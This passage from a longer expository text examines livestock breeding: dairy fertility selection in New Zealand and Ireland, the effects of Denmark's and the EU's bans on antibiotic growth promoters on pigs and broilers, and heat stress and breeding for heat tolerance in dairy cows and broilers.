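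Daughter pregnancy rate is hard to select for, even with perfect records, because its heritability is low. McWhorter estimates it at 2.9%, up from an earlier estimate of 1.4%, so breeders still need records from many daughters to judge a bull.

### Breeding fertility back

Ireland and New Zealand responded by changing what they selected for. Both countries rank bulls on an index that sums each bull's breeding values, weighted by their effect on profit. New Zealand added a fertility breeding value to its index, and the Irish Economic Breeding Index includes calving interval and survival. The weighting changes which cows rank highest. In the Irish trial, the high-production strain had a breeding value for milk of 253 kg and the New Zealand strain 30 kg, but the New Zealand strain scored higher on the index, at €51 against €44.

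DairyNZ, the New Zealand dairy industry's research body, tested how much difference the fertility breeding value makes. Its researchers arranged 2,800 matings and kept 289 heifer calves with high genetic merit for fertility and 276 with low merit. They balanced the two groups for milk production, body weight and share of North American ancestry. In their first lactation, 87% of the high group were inseminated within three weeks of the start of mating, against 48% of the low group (DairyNZ, 2020). Neither ancestry nor milk production explains the gap, so a breeder can select for fertility among cows with North American ancestors without giving up milk production.

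Crossbreeding works faster. Teagasc compared Holstein-Friesians with other breeds and crosses on an Irish farm between 2001 and 2003.

| | Holstein-Friesian | Montbéliarde and Normande | First crosses with Holstein-Friesian | Norwegian Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In calf after six weeks | 56% | 58% | 69% | 74% |
| Empty at the end of the season | 19% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

The crosses got in calf faster than either parent breed. This is an example of hybrid vigour, which arises partly because crossing masks harmful recessive variants. The benefit is largest in the first cross and usually shrinks if farmers breed the crosses with each other. The purebred Norwegian Reds did best at six weeks.

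National results have been slower to improve. The average six-week in-calf rate in a New Zealand survey from 1998 to 2000 was 68%, and Farmers Weekly gives 66% for 2013. Over those years farmers induced fewer calvings and lost access to oestradiol, one of the hormones they had used on cows that were not cycling. Genetic fertility may have risen as this support declined, but the averages alone can't confirm it. According to Rural News Group (2016), the Holstein-Friesian breed society claimed that genetics had improved the in-calf rate by only 1% per decade across all breeds, with its own breed improving fastest. Rural News Group's *LIC Reports Record Six-Week In-Calf Rate for Dairy Herds* reports a record for the 2025-26 season. In Ireland, Teagasc's *Dairy Levy Research Update* (2014) noted that fertility had improved but was still the biggest cause of involuntary culling.

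North American Holsteins have changed too. UW-Madison Extension (2023) reports that US Holsteins' observed fertility and their genetic merit for pregnancy rate both stopped falling and began to rise in 2002. It credits much of the rise in observed fertility to hormone programmes. The genetic trend is better evidence of a change in the cows themselves, but its size is uncertain because it comes from herds where many cows were given hormones.

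The North American cows in the strain trials carried genes from before this recovery, so the trials probably exaggerate the weakness of today's animals, though it is hard to say by how much. McWhorter gives an average pregnancy rate of 31.9% per 21-day cycle for US Holsteins, which works out at 54% pregnant after six weeks, the same as for the North American cows on New Zealand grass. But the US cows have hormone programmes and richer feed to help them, and probably produce much more milk, so the match may be a coincidence.

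Talmón, Mendoza and Carriquiry (2022) found in *Holstein strain affects energy and feed efficiency in a grazing dairy system* that the New Zealand strain still had an advantage on grass alone. Its milk contained 13% more energy, and it converted feed into milk more efficiently. They measured nine cows of each strain for only a week in mid-lactation, which can't show how well either strain conceives. A fair test of fertility would put daughters of current North American and New Zealand bulls on the same pasture and give them 12 weeks to get in calf without hormones. It would need about 350 cows of each strain to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point gap in the share of cows in calf at six weeks.

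## Antibiotics, and what happened when routine use was banned

Few farmers withdraw support from their animals all at once, but since 1986 several governments have banned the routine use of antibiotics across whole industries. Farm records from before and after the bans show how much the animals relied on the drugs.

### Growth, prevention and treatment

A farmer can give antibiotics to a sick animal to treat it, to healthy animals to prevent disease, or to a whole herd at low doses in the feed to make the animals grow faster on less feed. These uses overlap. Evans and Wegener, who studied salmonella in Danish livestock, note that growth promotion in the United States also included some prevention, which European rules did not allow. Vets may also treat a whole pen when only some animals are ill.

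The main source on the Danish withdrawal is *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003), the report of an independent panel that the World Health Organization convened. Before the withdrawal, most Danish pigs and broilers received antibiotics for most of their lives. Afterwards, the average broiler received them for 0.4 days of its 42-day life, and the average pig for 7.9 days of its 170-day life.

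Researchers have proposed several ways low doses could raise growth. The drugs may suppress mild infections that sap an animal's energy and appetite without making it visibly ill. They may help the animal absorb more of its feed by reducing the gut bacteria that compete for nutrients and irritate the gut wall. They may also dampen inflammation directly. If the first explanation is right, part of what farmers called growth promotion was disease prevention, and the drugs should help most where infections are common.

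In pigs, antibiotics mainly masked a weakness at weaning. A sow's milk contains antibodies that protect the piglet's gut. Commercial farms wean piglets abruptly at a few weeks old, just as they encounter new feed, pen-mates and germs. Toxin-producing strains of *E. coli* can then multiply and cause diarrhoea.

Broilers are vulnerable to necrotic enteritis, in which the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens* destroys the gut lining. It often follows coccidiosis, a parasitic infection that damages the gut.

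### Sweden and Denmark

Sweden ended the use of growth promoters in 1986, before any other country in Europe. *Weaner production with low antimicrobial usage* notes that more piglets then died after weaning and the survivors grew more slowly.

Denmark stopped using antibiotic growth promoters in stages. The government banned one, avoparcin, in 1995. The industry stopped giving any to broilers and finishers (pigs over 35 kg) in February 1998, and to weaners (younger pigs) by the end of 1999. The table compares averages from before and after, using the WHO panel's figures. The pig feed averages are calculated from the panel's yearly data.

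| | Deaths | Growth | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaners, 1995–98 and 1999–2001 | 2.9% → 3.5% | 422 → 411 g a day | 98.0 → 99.3 units per pig |
| Finishers, 1995–97 and 1998–2001 | 3.1% → 3.5% | 761 → 806 g a day | 2.92 → 2.90 units per kg of growth |
| Broilers, 1995–97 and 1998–2000 | 4.1% → 4.0% | 1,959 → 2,012 g at 42 days | 1.74 → 1.78 kg per kg of growth |

(A feed unit is a Danish measure of the energy in feed, and the weaner figure includes what the sow ate.)

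Weaners did worse on all three measures. In a study of more than 100 farms, treatments for diarrhoea rose from about 0.4 per pig per month in the six months before the withdrawal to about 1.0 in the six months after, and stayed high for a year. Farmers seldom had a laboratory confirm the disease, so treatments may have risen by more than diarrhoea did.

Some of the weaners' losses may have had other causes. The "after" period includes 1999, the year of slowest growth, when many weaners still received growth promoters for part of the year. Feed use rose mainly between 1997 and 1998, from 97.1 to 99.4 units, before the industry withdrew the drugs from weaners.

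Olaquindox and carbadox made up 78% by weight of the growth promoters used in 1999. Both act against *E. coli*, which most of the others hardly affect. The EU banned the two drugs that year because they might harm farm workers. The WHO panel thought that many of the effects in weaners were probably due to the loss of these drugs, which had mostly served to prevent disease.

Finishers were treated for diarrhoea more often at first, but the treatment rate returned to its old level within a year. Their death and growth rates were already rising before 1998, and the panel could not detect an effect of the withdrawal on either.

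Progress in breeding and farming partly hid the effect of the withdrawal on growth. Danish pigs took 173.9 days to reach 100 kg in 1997 and 171.5 days in 2001. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have taken 169.9 days in 2001, four fewer than in 1997, so the withdrawal may have added 1.6 days.

In five controlled experiments by the Danish pig industry, growth promoters made pigs grow 10.8% faster on average, but weaners on working farms grew only 2.6% more slowly without them. The drugs may have done less on ordinary farms than in the experiments. Farmers may also have replaced them with better hygiene, different feed or more space, as well as with the extra treatments. Nobody measured how many farms made these changes or what they cost, so the published losses leave out some of the work of replacing the drugs.

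### Broilers kept another drug

The broiler results look like the best evidence that modern animals can do without routine antibiotics. *The effect of discontinuing the use of antimicrobial growth promoters* (2001) analysed 6,815 flocks from November 1995 to July 1999. After adjustment for other factors, birds raised without growth promoters needed 0.9% more feed per kilogram of growth, less than half the rise in the raw averages. Farmers' savings on growth promoters almost exactly covered the cost of the extra feed. *Tracing the Impact of Non-Use of Antimicrobial Growth Promotors*, which followed broiler farms from 1994 to 2004, found no effect on production.

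Deaths rose to 4.5% in 1998, the year of the withdrawal, but were down to 3.8% in both of the next two years. The industry had feared necrotic enteritis and set up a fund to compensate farmers. Vets diagnosed the disease in 25 of 1,700 flocks in the first year, up from one or two flocks a year before the withdrawal, and farmers claimed only 15% of the fund.

However, Danish broilers continued to receive ionophores in their first 18 to 20 days. These antimicrobials, which farmers use against coccidiosis, also give some protection against necrotic enteritis by preventing the gut damage that leads to it and possibly by suppressing the bacterium that causes it. When researchers in Denmark and elsewhere replaced ionophores with coccidiosis vaccines, severe outbreaks of necrotic enteritis followed.

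Danish broiler farmers stopped using growth promoters but kept using ionophores, which are antimicrobials that protect against the same disease. The small losses therefore show that broilers hardly needed growth promoters as long as they had ionophores, but not how the birds would have done without either.

### Did sick animals need more treatment?

*Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production* reports that total antimicrobial use in Danish animals fell by 35% between 1996 and 2003, while use for treatment roughly doubled, largely because of weaners (newly weaned pigs). This suggests that routine use had been hiding a problem that farmers then had to treat, but the result depends heavily on using 1996 as the starting point.

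| Tonnes used in Danish food animals | 1994 | 1996 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth promoters | 115.8 | 105.5 | almost none |
| Treatment | 89.9 | 48.0 | 93.7 |

Antibiotic use for treatment doubled between 1996 and 2001, which brought it back to about its 1994 level. Much of the fall between 1994 and 1996 was probably due to a limit the government set in 1995 on the profit vets could make from selling antibiotics. 1996 is closer to the withdrawal of growth promoters, but farms had used about as much medicine in 1994, when the promoters were still in the feed.

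Tonnage is also a poor measure of antibiotic use. A pig needs 4 mg of tylosin per kilogram of body weight a day but 25 mg of chlortetracycline, so a switch between drugs can change the tonnage without changing how many pigs get treated. Measured in standard daily doses, about 77% of the antibiotics given to Danish pigs of known age in 2001 went to weaners. That agrees with the other evidence that pigs depend on medicine most in the period after weaning.

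The Danish results have been controversial from the start. The WHO panel found "no serious negative effects" and put the cost at 7.75 kroner (€1.04) per pig, just over 1% of production costs. *WHO weighs in on antimicrobial debate again*, a news item from the American Veterinary Medical Association, describes a review from the same year that concluded the European withdrawals had significantly increased disease in animals. Both conclusions can be true, because diarrhoea in weaners can become much more common without adding much to the cost of a pig.

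Some claims about harm from the ban were exaggerated. One review reported a 600% rise in gut infections, but Schlundt and Aarestrup (2017), in *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals*, could not find that figure in the sources the review cited. They also objected that the review compared piglet deaths only in the years immediately before and after the ban, which gave a rise from 2.7% to 3.5%. That objection is reasonable, but the WHO averages over several years still show a rise of 0.6 percentage points.

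EMA and EFSA, the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, cite a longer analysis by Aarestrup and colleagues, which found that pig productivity improved markedly while antimicrobial use fell. The agencies take this as a sign that the changes did no long-term harm to Danish pig production. The finding is good evidence that the industry could prosper without growth promoters, but weaker evidence that the pigs had not needed them, because genetic progress and better housing would have raised productivity anyway.

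### The later bans

The EU's general ban on antibiotic growth promoters took effect in 2006. It provides a less useful before-and-after comparison than the Danish ban because the EU had already banned avoparcin in 1997 and six other growth promoters in 1999. Farms in 2006 gave up only the few that remained, and they could still use ionophores against coccidiosis.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration ended the use of medically important antibiotics for growth in 2017 and put their remaining uses in feed and water under veterinary control. Farmers could still use them for prevention, sometimes at similar doses. Many American animals may still have been getting preventive antibiotics after 2017, so we cannot use a fall in sales to judge how they do without them.

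### Zinc oxide

Danish pig farmers also had a non-antibiotic substitute, zinc oxide. At 2,000 to 3,000 parts per million in weaner feed, it makes diarrhoea less common and less severe. EMA and EFSA report that its use in Danish pig production tripled between 2005 and 2011, to about 500 tonnes a year. Zinc builds up in soil when farmers spread the manure, and the EU ended the medicinal use of zinc oxide for piglets in June 2022.

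Piglets received more antibiotics after the EU banned medicinal zinc, according to DTU National Food Institute's *EU ban on medicinal zinc for animals* (2023), which reports results from DANMAP, Denmark's programme for monitoring antimicrobial use and resistance. Total use in animals still fell in the year covered, to about 86 tonnes. In the following year's results, DTU National Food Institute (2024) reported greater use of neomycin and apramycin, two antibiotics against gut infections, and attributed the increased antibiotic use in piglets to the end of medicinal zinc and the larger number of piglets.

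New prescribing rules make it harder to isolate the effect of zinc. Kruse (2025) points out that since January 2022 Danish vets have had to follow the dose and duration on a medicine's label. Before then, they often prescribed lower doses for fewer days, so antibiotic use could have risen even if no more piglets had fallen ill. Counting sick piglets per thousand weaned would avoid both problems, because neither longer courses nor extra piglets would raise that number.

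Antibiotic use in Danish animals came to 87.46 tonnes in 2024, the latest year reported, just under 1% more than the year before, according to DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025). Pigs received 84% of it, cattle 9% and poultry 1%. Diarrhoea after weaning is still the main reason for using antibiotics in Danish pigs, according to PIG-PARADIGM's *Impact for veterinarians, decision makers and authorities on veterinary regulation*, a report on a research project's 2026 meeting. More than two decades after growth promoters were withdrawn, Danish farmers still use other products to manage the weakness that growth promoters had helped control.

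### What a ban can show about genes

A ban ends routine use of the drug while the animals' genes stay nearly the same, at least over the first year or two. If the animals then do worse, they depended on the drug in those conditions. As with the hypothetical lame cows, only a control line could show whether selection had made the animals dependent, and none of the national bans included one.

Early weaning is the most obvious rival explanation in pigs. Wild piglets give up milk gradually over several months, so abrupt weaning at four weeks strains almost any piglet. Genes also affect which piglets fall ill, because some inherit a gut lining that certain *E. coli* strains cannot attach to. Breeders could therefore select for resistance, but that doesn't mean selection for growth or leanness had reduced it.

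Hygiene and management also make a large difference. *Weaner production with low antimicrobial usage* cites two Danish studies in which differences between farms accounted for 38% and 40% of the variation in antimicrobial use. Danish farms mostly buy from the same few breeding lines, so genes are unlikely to explain much of that variation. Infection also has an effect. *Denmark* (2025), an article on the pig-industry news site 3tres3, reports that herds with the PRRS virus throughout 2024 used about 8% more antibiotics than herds without it, though the infected herds may have differed in other ways, such as being in areas with more pig farms.

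Antibiotic use on British pig farms was 72% lower in 2025 than in 2015, according to 3tres3's *UK* (2026). Breeders could hardly have restored enough disease resistance in ten years to explain that drop, so much of the earlier use must have been unnecessary or have made up for the way farms kept the animals. But better vaccination and cleaner barns also compensate for weak disease resistance, so the pigs may still need as much support as before.

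The history of growth promoters also counts against a simple genetic explanation. Trials in recent decades have generally found smaller gains from the drugs than trials before the 1980s did, although the five Danish experiments still found a large one. If selection had steadily made animals more dependent on antibiotics, and nothing else had changed, the gains should have grown. But barns also became cleaner and feed improved, and these changes may have provided much of the benefit that once came from the drugs. The smaller gains are therefore compatible with a hidden genetic decline, but they are not evidence for one.

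### Fast and slow broilers

Dutch data come closer to a comparison of genotypes, because many farms in the Netherlands keep slower-growing broilers. The SDa, the Dutch institute that monitors antibiotic use on farms, reports these farms separately from conventional ones. The farms with slower-growing birds have used much less antibiotic, as we would expect if selection for growth had weakened conventional birds.

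Dutch farms also usually give slower-growing broilers more space than fast-growing ones, and often daylight and material to peck at, because the welfare labels that require slower breeds also require better housing. Less crowding could reduce disease in any breed.

The birds' longer lives also affect the figures. Suppose every flock gets one four-day course of antibiotics soon after hatching and none later. A flock slaughtered at 42 days spends 9.5% of its life on antibiotics, and a flock slaughtered at 56 days spends 7.1%. The slower breed appears to use a quarter less even though both flocks were ill equally often. Comparing courses per bird would remove this effect. To remove the effect of housing as well, a farmer would have to keep both breeds in both kinds of barn.

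### Who pays for resistance

When an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, the resistant ones have less competition and multiply. Some can reach people through meat, manure or farm workers, or pass their resistance genes to bacteria that infect people. The farmer pays for the drug and benefits from healthier animals, but patients who may live far from the farm bear the risk that a medicine will fail, which is an external cost in economists' terms.

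Denmark banned the antibiotic avoparcin because it is closely related to vancomycin, which doctors use against serious infections, and bacteria that resist one often resist the other. *Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock* reports a marked decline in vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a type of gut bacteria, in Danish pigs after the ban. A study in the Netherlands found significantly fewer of these bacteria in farm animals and healthy people within two years of a ban there.

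The benefit to patients is harder to measure. The WHO panel noted that illness from bacteria resistant to growth promoters was rare in Denmark both before and after the withdrawal, so the ban was mainly a precaution. More treatment can also create resistance. The panel thought the greater use of tetracycline in Danish livestock had probably made tetracycline resistance more common in one type of salmonella, though doctors rarely treat salmonella with that drug.

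Resistance also varies widely between kinds of livestock. In the Netherlands, 25.6% of *E. coli* samples from broilers were resistant to fluoroquinolones, which doctors also use, compared with 1.7% of samples from pigs, according to Wageningen University & Research's *MARAN 2024 decline in antibiotic resistance in animals is levelling off*.

A farmer who gives up antibiotics while others keep using them bears the full cost and gets only a tiny share of the benefit, which is a good argument for rules that apply to everyone. Denmark's "yellow card" scheme limits each herd's use. 3tres3's *Denmark to significantly lower antibiotic use limit in pigs* (2025) reports that the government planned to lower the limit by 20%, as part of an effort to cut antibiotic use by 8% by 2027.

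Some American companies tried to get consumers to pay for the change instead. Tyson Foods and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A promised chicken raised with "no antibiotics ever", but Tyson dropped the promise in 2023 and Chick-fil-A in 2024. Both moved to a standard that excludes only antibiotics important to human medicine, and Chick-fil-A said it needed to maintain its supply of chicken. The old promise had ruled out ionophores, which count as antibiotics in the United States, so Danish broilers would not have qualified, because Danish producers kept using ionophores after they gave up growth promoters. Doctors don't use ionophores, so the new standard lets farmers use them again while still avoiding most of the harm to public health.

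External costs can also distort breeding. If breeders weight each trait by its effect on farm profit, they will give little weight to a disease that farmers can control with a cheap antibiotic. They would select more strongly for resistance to that disease if farmers also had to pay for the antibiotic resistance that the drug's use contributes to.

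## Heat stress in high-yielding cows and fast-growing broilers

Fans and sprinklers help an animal cope with heat, much of which it makes itself. Part of the energy in feed ends up in milk or meat, and nearly all the rest turns into heat, so an animal that eats more to produce more also has more heat to get rid of.

### The heat balance

A cow's body temperature stays steady only if she loses heat as fast as she makes it. Some heat passes from her skin to the air, but only while the air is cooler. The rest leaves by evaporation when she sweats or pants, and this works less well as humidity rises.

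The table gives a rough daily energy budget for two 650 kg cows. It assumes each cow needs 64 megajoules (MJ) of usable feed energy to maintain her body, and that a kilogram of milk contains 3.1 MJ but takes 4.9 MJ of usable feed energy to make.

| Milk per day | Feed energy | Energy in milk | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 162 MJ | 62 MJ | 100 MJ |
| 40 kg | 260 MJ | 124 MJ | 136 MJ |

The second cow produces twice as much milk but only 36% more heat, because both cows have bodies of the same size to maintain. She produces about a third less heat per kilogram of milk. But she has no more skin than the first cow. On a day when the air is as warm as her skin, she would have to evaporate about 15 litres more water to lose the extra 36 MJ.

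A cow that can't lose heat fast enough eats less, which reduces the heat from fermentation in her rumen, and her milk yield falls. In *Genomic Selection Improves Heat Tolerance in Dairy Cattle*, Garner, Douglas and colleagues (2016) cite experiments in which eating less explained only 35 to 50% of the fall in milk. Some of the rest may be due to the energy she uses to keep cool, since heat stress can raise a cow's maintenance energy needs by up to 25%. In the energy budget above, a 25% rise would be 16 MJ a day, about the energy in five kilograms of milk.

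### Measuring heat

Researchers usually combine temperature and humidity in a temperature-humidity index (THI). Hagiya, Atagi and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic evaluation of heat tolerance in Holstein cows in Japan*, used a common version:

$$\text{THI} = (1.8T + 32) - (0.55 - 0.0055H)(1.8T - 26)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius and $H$ the relative humidity as a percentage. The first bracket converts the temperature to Fahrenheit, and the rest subtracts an allowance for dry air. At 30°C, the index is 78 at 50% humidity and 84 at 90%.

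Most studies assume that yield starts to fall at some threshold of the temperature-humidity index. *Genetic component of heat stress in dairy cattle, parameter estimation* (Ravagnolo and Misztal, 2000) used 72 for Holsteins in Georgia, which is about 25°C at 50% humidity. The Japanese study used 60, or about 16°C at the same humidity. *Estimation of Genetic Parameters of Heat Tolerance for Production Traits* (Campos, Chud and colleagues, 2022) used 70 for milk in Canada, but 57 for fat and 58 for protein.

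These thresholds are hard to compare. The Canadian study used each day's highest temperature, while the Japanese one used the daily average. The formulas also differ, so a score of 60 on one version is equivalent to 68 on another, according to Cheruiyot, Haile-Mariam and colleagues (2022) in *Improving Genomic Selection for Heat Tolerance in Dairy Cattle*. The index also leaves out wind and sunshine, which affect cows at pasture.

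There may be no sharp threshold at which heat starts to reduce milk yield. Palandri, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency data reveal limits of adaptation to heat in animal agriculture*, estimated the curve for Israeli cows without assuming its shape, and found that yield declined gently at first and more steeply as the heat increased.

### Milk yield against heat tolerance

Ravagnolo and Misztal matched 119,205 milk records from 15,002 first-lactation cows to the weather at nearby stations. They estimated breeding values for yield in mild weather and for heat tolerance, measured as the change in yield with each point of the temperature-humidity index (THI) above 72. At a THI of 86, about 36°C and 50% humidity, genetic variation in heat tolerance was as large as that in yield. The genetic correlation between yield and heat tolerance was -0.36.

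By these figures, if selection in mild weather raises the breeding value for yield by one standard deviation, heat tolerance at a THI of 86 falls by 0.36 of a standard deviation. Yield on such a hot day therefore still rises, but by only 0.64 of a standard deviation. The figures also imply a genetic correlation of 0.57 between yield in mild weather and yield at a THI of 86, low enough for many cows to rank differently in the two conditions. At a THI of 79, halfway to that extreme, yield would rise by 0.82 of a standard deviation and the correlation would be 0.87.

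Some of this could be the effect of scale that also appeared in the mice and broilers. Israeli farms without cooling lost about 12% of their milk on their hottest days, when conditions were roughly equivalent to a THI of 86. But if heat cut every cow's milk by 12%, the best cows would lose only 12% of their genetic advantage, not 36%. The comparison is loose because the cows and countries differ, but it suggests that scale is not the whole explanation.

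Later estimates vary in size, but nearly all are negative. Hagiya and colleagues found -0.44 with a simple model, and -0.13 to -0.46 over the lactation with a more flexible one. Campos and colleagues found -0.13 to -0.21 in Canada and cite estimates of -0.16 to -0.18 from Belgium and -0.31 to -0.51 from Italy. *Genomic selection for heat tolerance in Australian dairy cattle* (Nguyen and Haile-Mariam, 2016) reports correlations of -0.75 to -0.85 between Holstein bulls' estimated breeding values for yield and for tolerance. These are not strictly genetic correlations, and analysing each lactation separately gave weaker ones.

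The choice of model may account for some of the trade-off. For fertility, *Effect of temperature-humidity index on the evolution of trade-offs* found a correlation close to zero in Holsteins, while earlier studies had generally found negative ones. All the earlier studies, like the Georgian, Japanese and Canadian studies of milk yield, assumed that heat has no effect up to a threshold and causes a linear decline beyond it.

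In Canada, bulls' breeding values ranked them in nearly the same order in heat as in comfortable weather, with a rank correlation above 0.95. Among the top 100 bulls, the correlation fell as low as 0.59 for milk, partly because bulls with nearly equal ratings change places easily. But breeders choose from this top group, so they could pick more heat-tolerant bulls without giving up much yield.

Misztal argues that cattle selected continually in cool climates would gradually do worse in the heat. The genetic trends fit this prediction. Heat tolerance measured by milk yield has declined in Japanese Holsteins, and Hagiya and colleagues cite a decline in Australia between 1990 and 2011. They also cite a US study in which the trend was close to zero for first lactations and negative for later ones. Cheruiyot and colleagues report that the share of Australian sires classed as heat-sensitive was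 7% higher in 2009–2017 than in 2003–2008. They attribute this to both selection for production and more extreme weather. Hotter weather could make bulls appear more heat-sensitive without any change in their genes. If yield falls faster the hotter it gets, a straight line fitted to data from hotter years will be steeper.

The decline is slow. Nguyen and Haile-Mariam estimated that each year of selection on Australia's main profit index would increase the milk Holsteins lose to heat by 0.001 litres per point of THI. In Queensland, the daily points above the threshold add up to about 2,210 a year, so each year of selection would add about 2 litres to a cow's annual loss. After 20 years the added loss would be 44 litres a year, which a farmer would never notice beside the gain in yield.

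### What cooling recovers

Palandri and colleagues analysed more than 320 million daily milk records from Israel from 2009 to 2020. Israeli Holsteins give about 12,000 kg of milk a year, the highest average in the world, and live in roofed sheds open to the outside air. The researchers measured heat by the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporating water can reach in the surrounding air. Compared with days averaging 10 to 12°C on this scale, cows gave 3.7% less milk at 22 to 24°C and 9.6% less above 26°C. The effect lasted more than ten days and built up, so that ten days in a row above 26°C reduced milk on the eleventh day by 26%.

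The cows lost a larger percentage of their milk to heat when they were more productive. The percentage loss in second and later lactations was more than twice that in first lactations. Because the losses are percentages, they already account for differences in yield. But the comparison is between cows of different ages, so it shows that higher production is associated with greater sensitivity to heat without showing the effect of selection.

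Farmers can cool cows with fans, which carry heat away from the skin, and sprinklers, which wet the coat so that evaporation cools the cow. The researchers asked 306 farm managers when they had installed such equipment. Cooling removed about half of the loss on days averaging 18 to 20°C, but less than 40% of it on days averaging above 24°C. These figures may overstate the benefit, since the farms that would benefit most probably installed the equipment first. Farms that also moved calvings from summer to winter or changed feeding times lost up to four percentage points less on the hottest days, though they may have differed in other ways.

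Humidity limits how much sprinklers can cool cows. At 35°C and 30% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 22°C, so a wet coat can become much cooler than the air. At the same air temperature and 80% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 32°C, so sprinklers provide little cooling.

The equipment still pays for itself quickly. On a 300-cow farm, it cost about $30,800 and saved about $22,500 worth of milk a year, before electricity, water and repairs. Sigdel (2018) cites an estimate that heat stress costs the US dairy industry between $897 million and $1.5 billion a year, and notes that cooling and shade raise farmers' costs without removing the problem.

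Cooling also makes heat tolerance harder for breeders to measure. Australian researchers could match milk records to data from public weather stations because most cows there have no barn to shelter in. If the cows were kept in well-cooled barns, the stations would record heat that the cows hardly felt, and the milk records of sensitive and tolerant cows would look more alike.

### Broilers in a closed house

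Chickens have no sweat glands, and feathers cover most of their skin, so in hot air they depend on panting. Selection has made broilers produce more heat. In the comparison of 1957 and 2001 strains, the weights and feed conversion on the modern diet imply that a 2001 bird ate about 4.3 kg of feed by 42 days and a 1957 bird about 1.15 kg. If a kilogram of feed supplied 13 MJ and a kilogram of growth stored 9 MJ, the 2001 bird produced about 32 MJ of heat over that period and the 1957 bird about 10 MJ.

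The modern bird was also much bigger, with about 2.8 times as much skin. By this estimate, it had only slightly more heat to lose through each square centimetre, and assuming different energy values could remove that gap. Much of a modern broiler's difficulty coping with hot weather may therefore come from its size. To separate the effect of size from that of lost heat tolerance, researchers need to keep fast- and slow-growing strains at the same high temperature and compare body temperature, growth and deaths at equal weights as well as equal ages.

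A broiler's size matters most when the ventilation fails. Suppose a closed house of 1,500 square metres, three metres high, holds 20,000 birds close to slaughter weight. Each bird gives off roughly 20 watts of heat, half of which warms the air directly. If the fans stopped and the walls and litter absorbed no heat, the air would warm by about 2°C a minute. Real houses warm more slowly, but the other half of the heat enters the air as water vapour, and the added humidity makes panting less effective. The same number of young birds weighing 400 g would produce about a quarter as much heat. Birds near slaughter weight die first because they produce the most heat, have the least skin for their weight and stand closest together.

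Many broiler houses in hot regions use tunnel ventilation, in which large fans at one end pull air along the length of the building. The moving air carries heat off the birds, and farmers can cool the incoming air by drawing it through wet pads. Like sprinklers, the pads can't cool air below its wet-bulb temperature. The fans help even in humid weather, but much less once the air is nearly as warm as the bird.

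A power cut is much more dangerous for broilers than for cows. In an open shed like those in Israel, cows without fans again lose about 12% of their milk on the hottest days. In a closed broiler house, losing the fans can kill the flock, so the farmer also needs a backup generator and an alarm. The fans there replace natural airflow as well as cooling the birds, and much of the danger comes from the building and the number of birds in it, regardless of their genes.

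### Breeding for heat tolerance

Australia was the first country to publish national breeding values for heat tolerance in dairy cattle, in 2017, according to *Impact of hot weather on animal performance and genetic strategies*. These values measure how quickly milk, fat and protein yields fall as the THI rises above 60. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 5, and an animal rated 105 should have a 5% smaller drop in production than average (Pryce, 2019). If an average cow lost 10% of her milk in a hot spell, a cow rated 105 would lose 9.5%.

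Garner and colleagues tested the predictions directly. From 390 heifers with DNA results, they chose the 24 with the highest predicted heat tolerance and the 24 with the lowest, and kept them for four days in chambers at 23 to 32°C. The people handling the cows didn't know which group each belonged to. By the fourth day, milk yield had fallen by 12.5% in the tolerant group and 17.4% in the susceptible one. The researchers had to take three susceptible cows out of the heat early, but none of the tolerant ones.

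The two groups started with similar yields, so lower milk production alone does not explain why the tolerant cows stayed cooler. In the heat, they ate more than the susceptible cows, yet their bodies were cooler and their skin was warmer. They were probably sending more blood to the skin and losing heat faster. Breeders can therefore improve heat tolerance without choosing low-yielding cows, although tolerance and high yield tend to conflict across the whole population.

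Selecting for heat tolerance alone would save much less milk than breeding for yield has added. Nguyen and Haile-Mariam calculated that each year of selection for tolerance would save an extra 8.3 litres of milk per Holstein cow in Queensland, and 2.4 litres in milder northern Victoria. By comparison, Dutch cows gained about 74 kg a year in genetic potential for milk between 1995 and 2022. Selecting for tolerance alone would probably also lower yield on cool days, because tolerance and yield are unfavourably correlated.

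Farmers instead choose bulls first on the profit index and then on heat tolerance, which the index leaves out. Cheruiyot and colleagues report that tolerance has been rising since 2017. In August 2024, however, only a third of the Holsteins in Australia's guide to good bulls were rated at or above the average of 100 for heat tolerance, according to the Yarrawonga Chronicle's *Heat tolerant bulls redefine breeding*. Shaffer and Nguyen's *Selection for heat tolerance* (2025) reports that more data have raised the reliability of these ratings for Holsteins from 0.38 to 0.48.

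A single gene variant can partly relieve heat stress in dairy cows. Senepol cattle, a Caribbean beef breed, carry a variant of the prolactin receptor gene that gives them a short, sleek coat. Breeders have crossed this "slick" variant into Holsteins because a shorter coat traps less heat. The coat itself need not reduce milk output, but the first crosses with a beef breed do, and recovering the lost milk takes several generations of crossing back to Holsteins. Choosing only bulls that carry the variant also leaves fewer bulls to choose from for every other trait.

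The naked-neck gene in chickens works in a similar way, by removing feathers from the neck and thinning them elsewhere. A broiler with more bare skin loses heat more easily, so it can keep eating and growing in hot weather, but it needs more feed to stay warm in a cool house. Whether the gene reduces output therefore depends on the climate, and a company that selects its birds in cool, controlled houses would see mainly the disadvantage.

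### When the high yielder still wins

A farmer may reasonably prefer a heat-sensitive cow if she gives more milk. Suppose one cow gives 40 kg a day in mild weather and loses 12% in the heat, while another gives 30 kg and loses 5%. On a hot day the first still gives 35.2 kg and the second 28.5 kg. The first cow would fall behind only if she lost more than about 29%, which is slightly more than Israeli cows lost on average after ten days of extreme heat. The estimates from Georgia also support this preference, since nearly two thirds of the genetic gain in yield remained even at a THI of 86.

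Nguyen and Haile-Mariam point out that, besides reducing milk yield, heat can end a lactation early, harm a cow's health and fertility, or kill her. They found that heat-tolerant Holstein bulls tended to have better breeding values for fertility, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.39, so recent selection for fertility may already have slowed the decline in heat tolerance.

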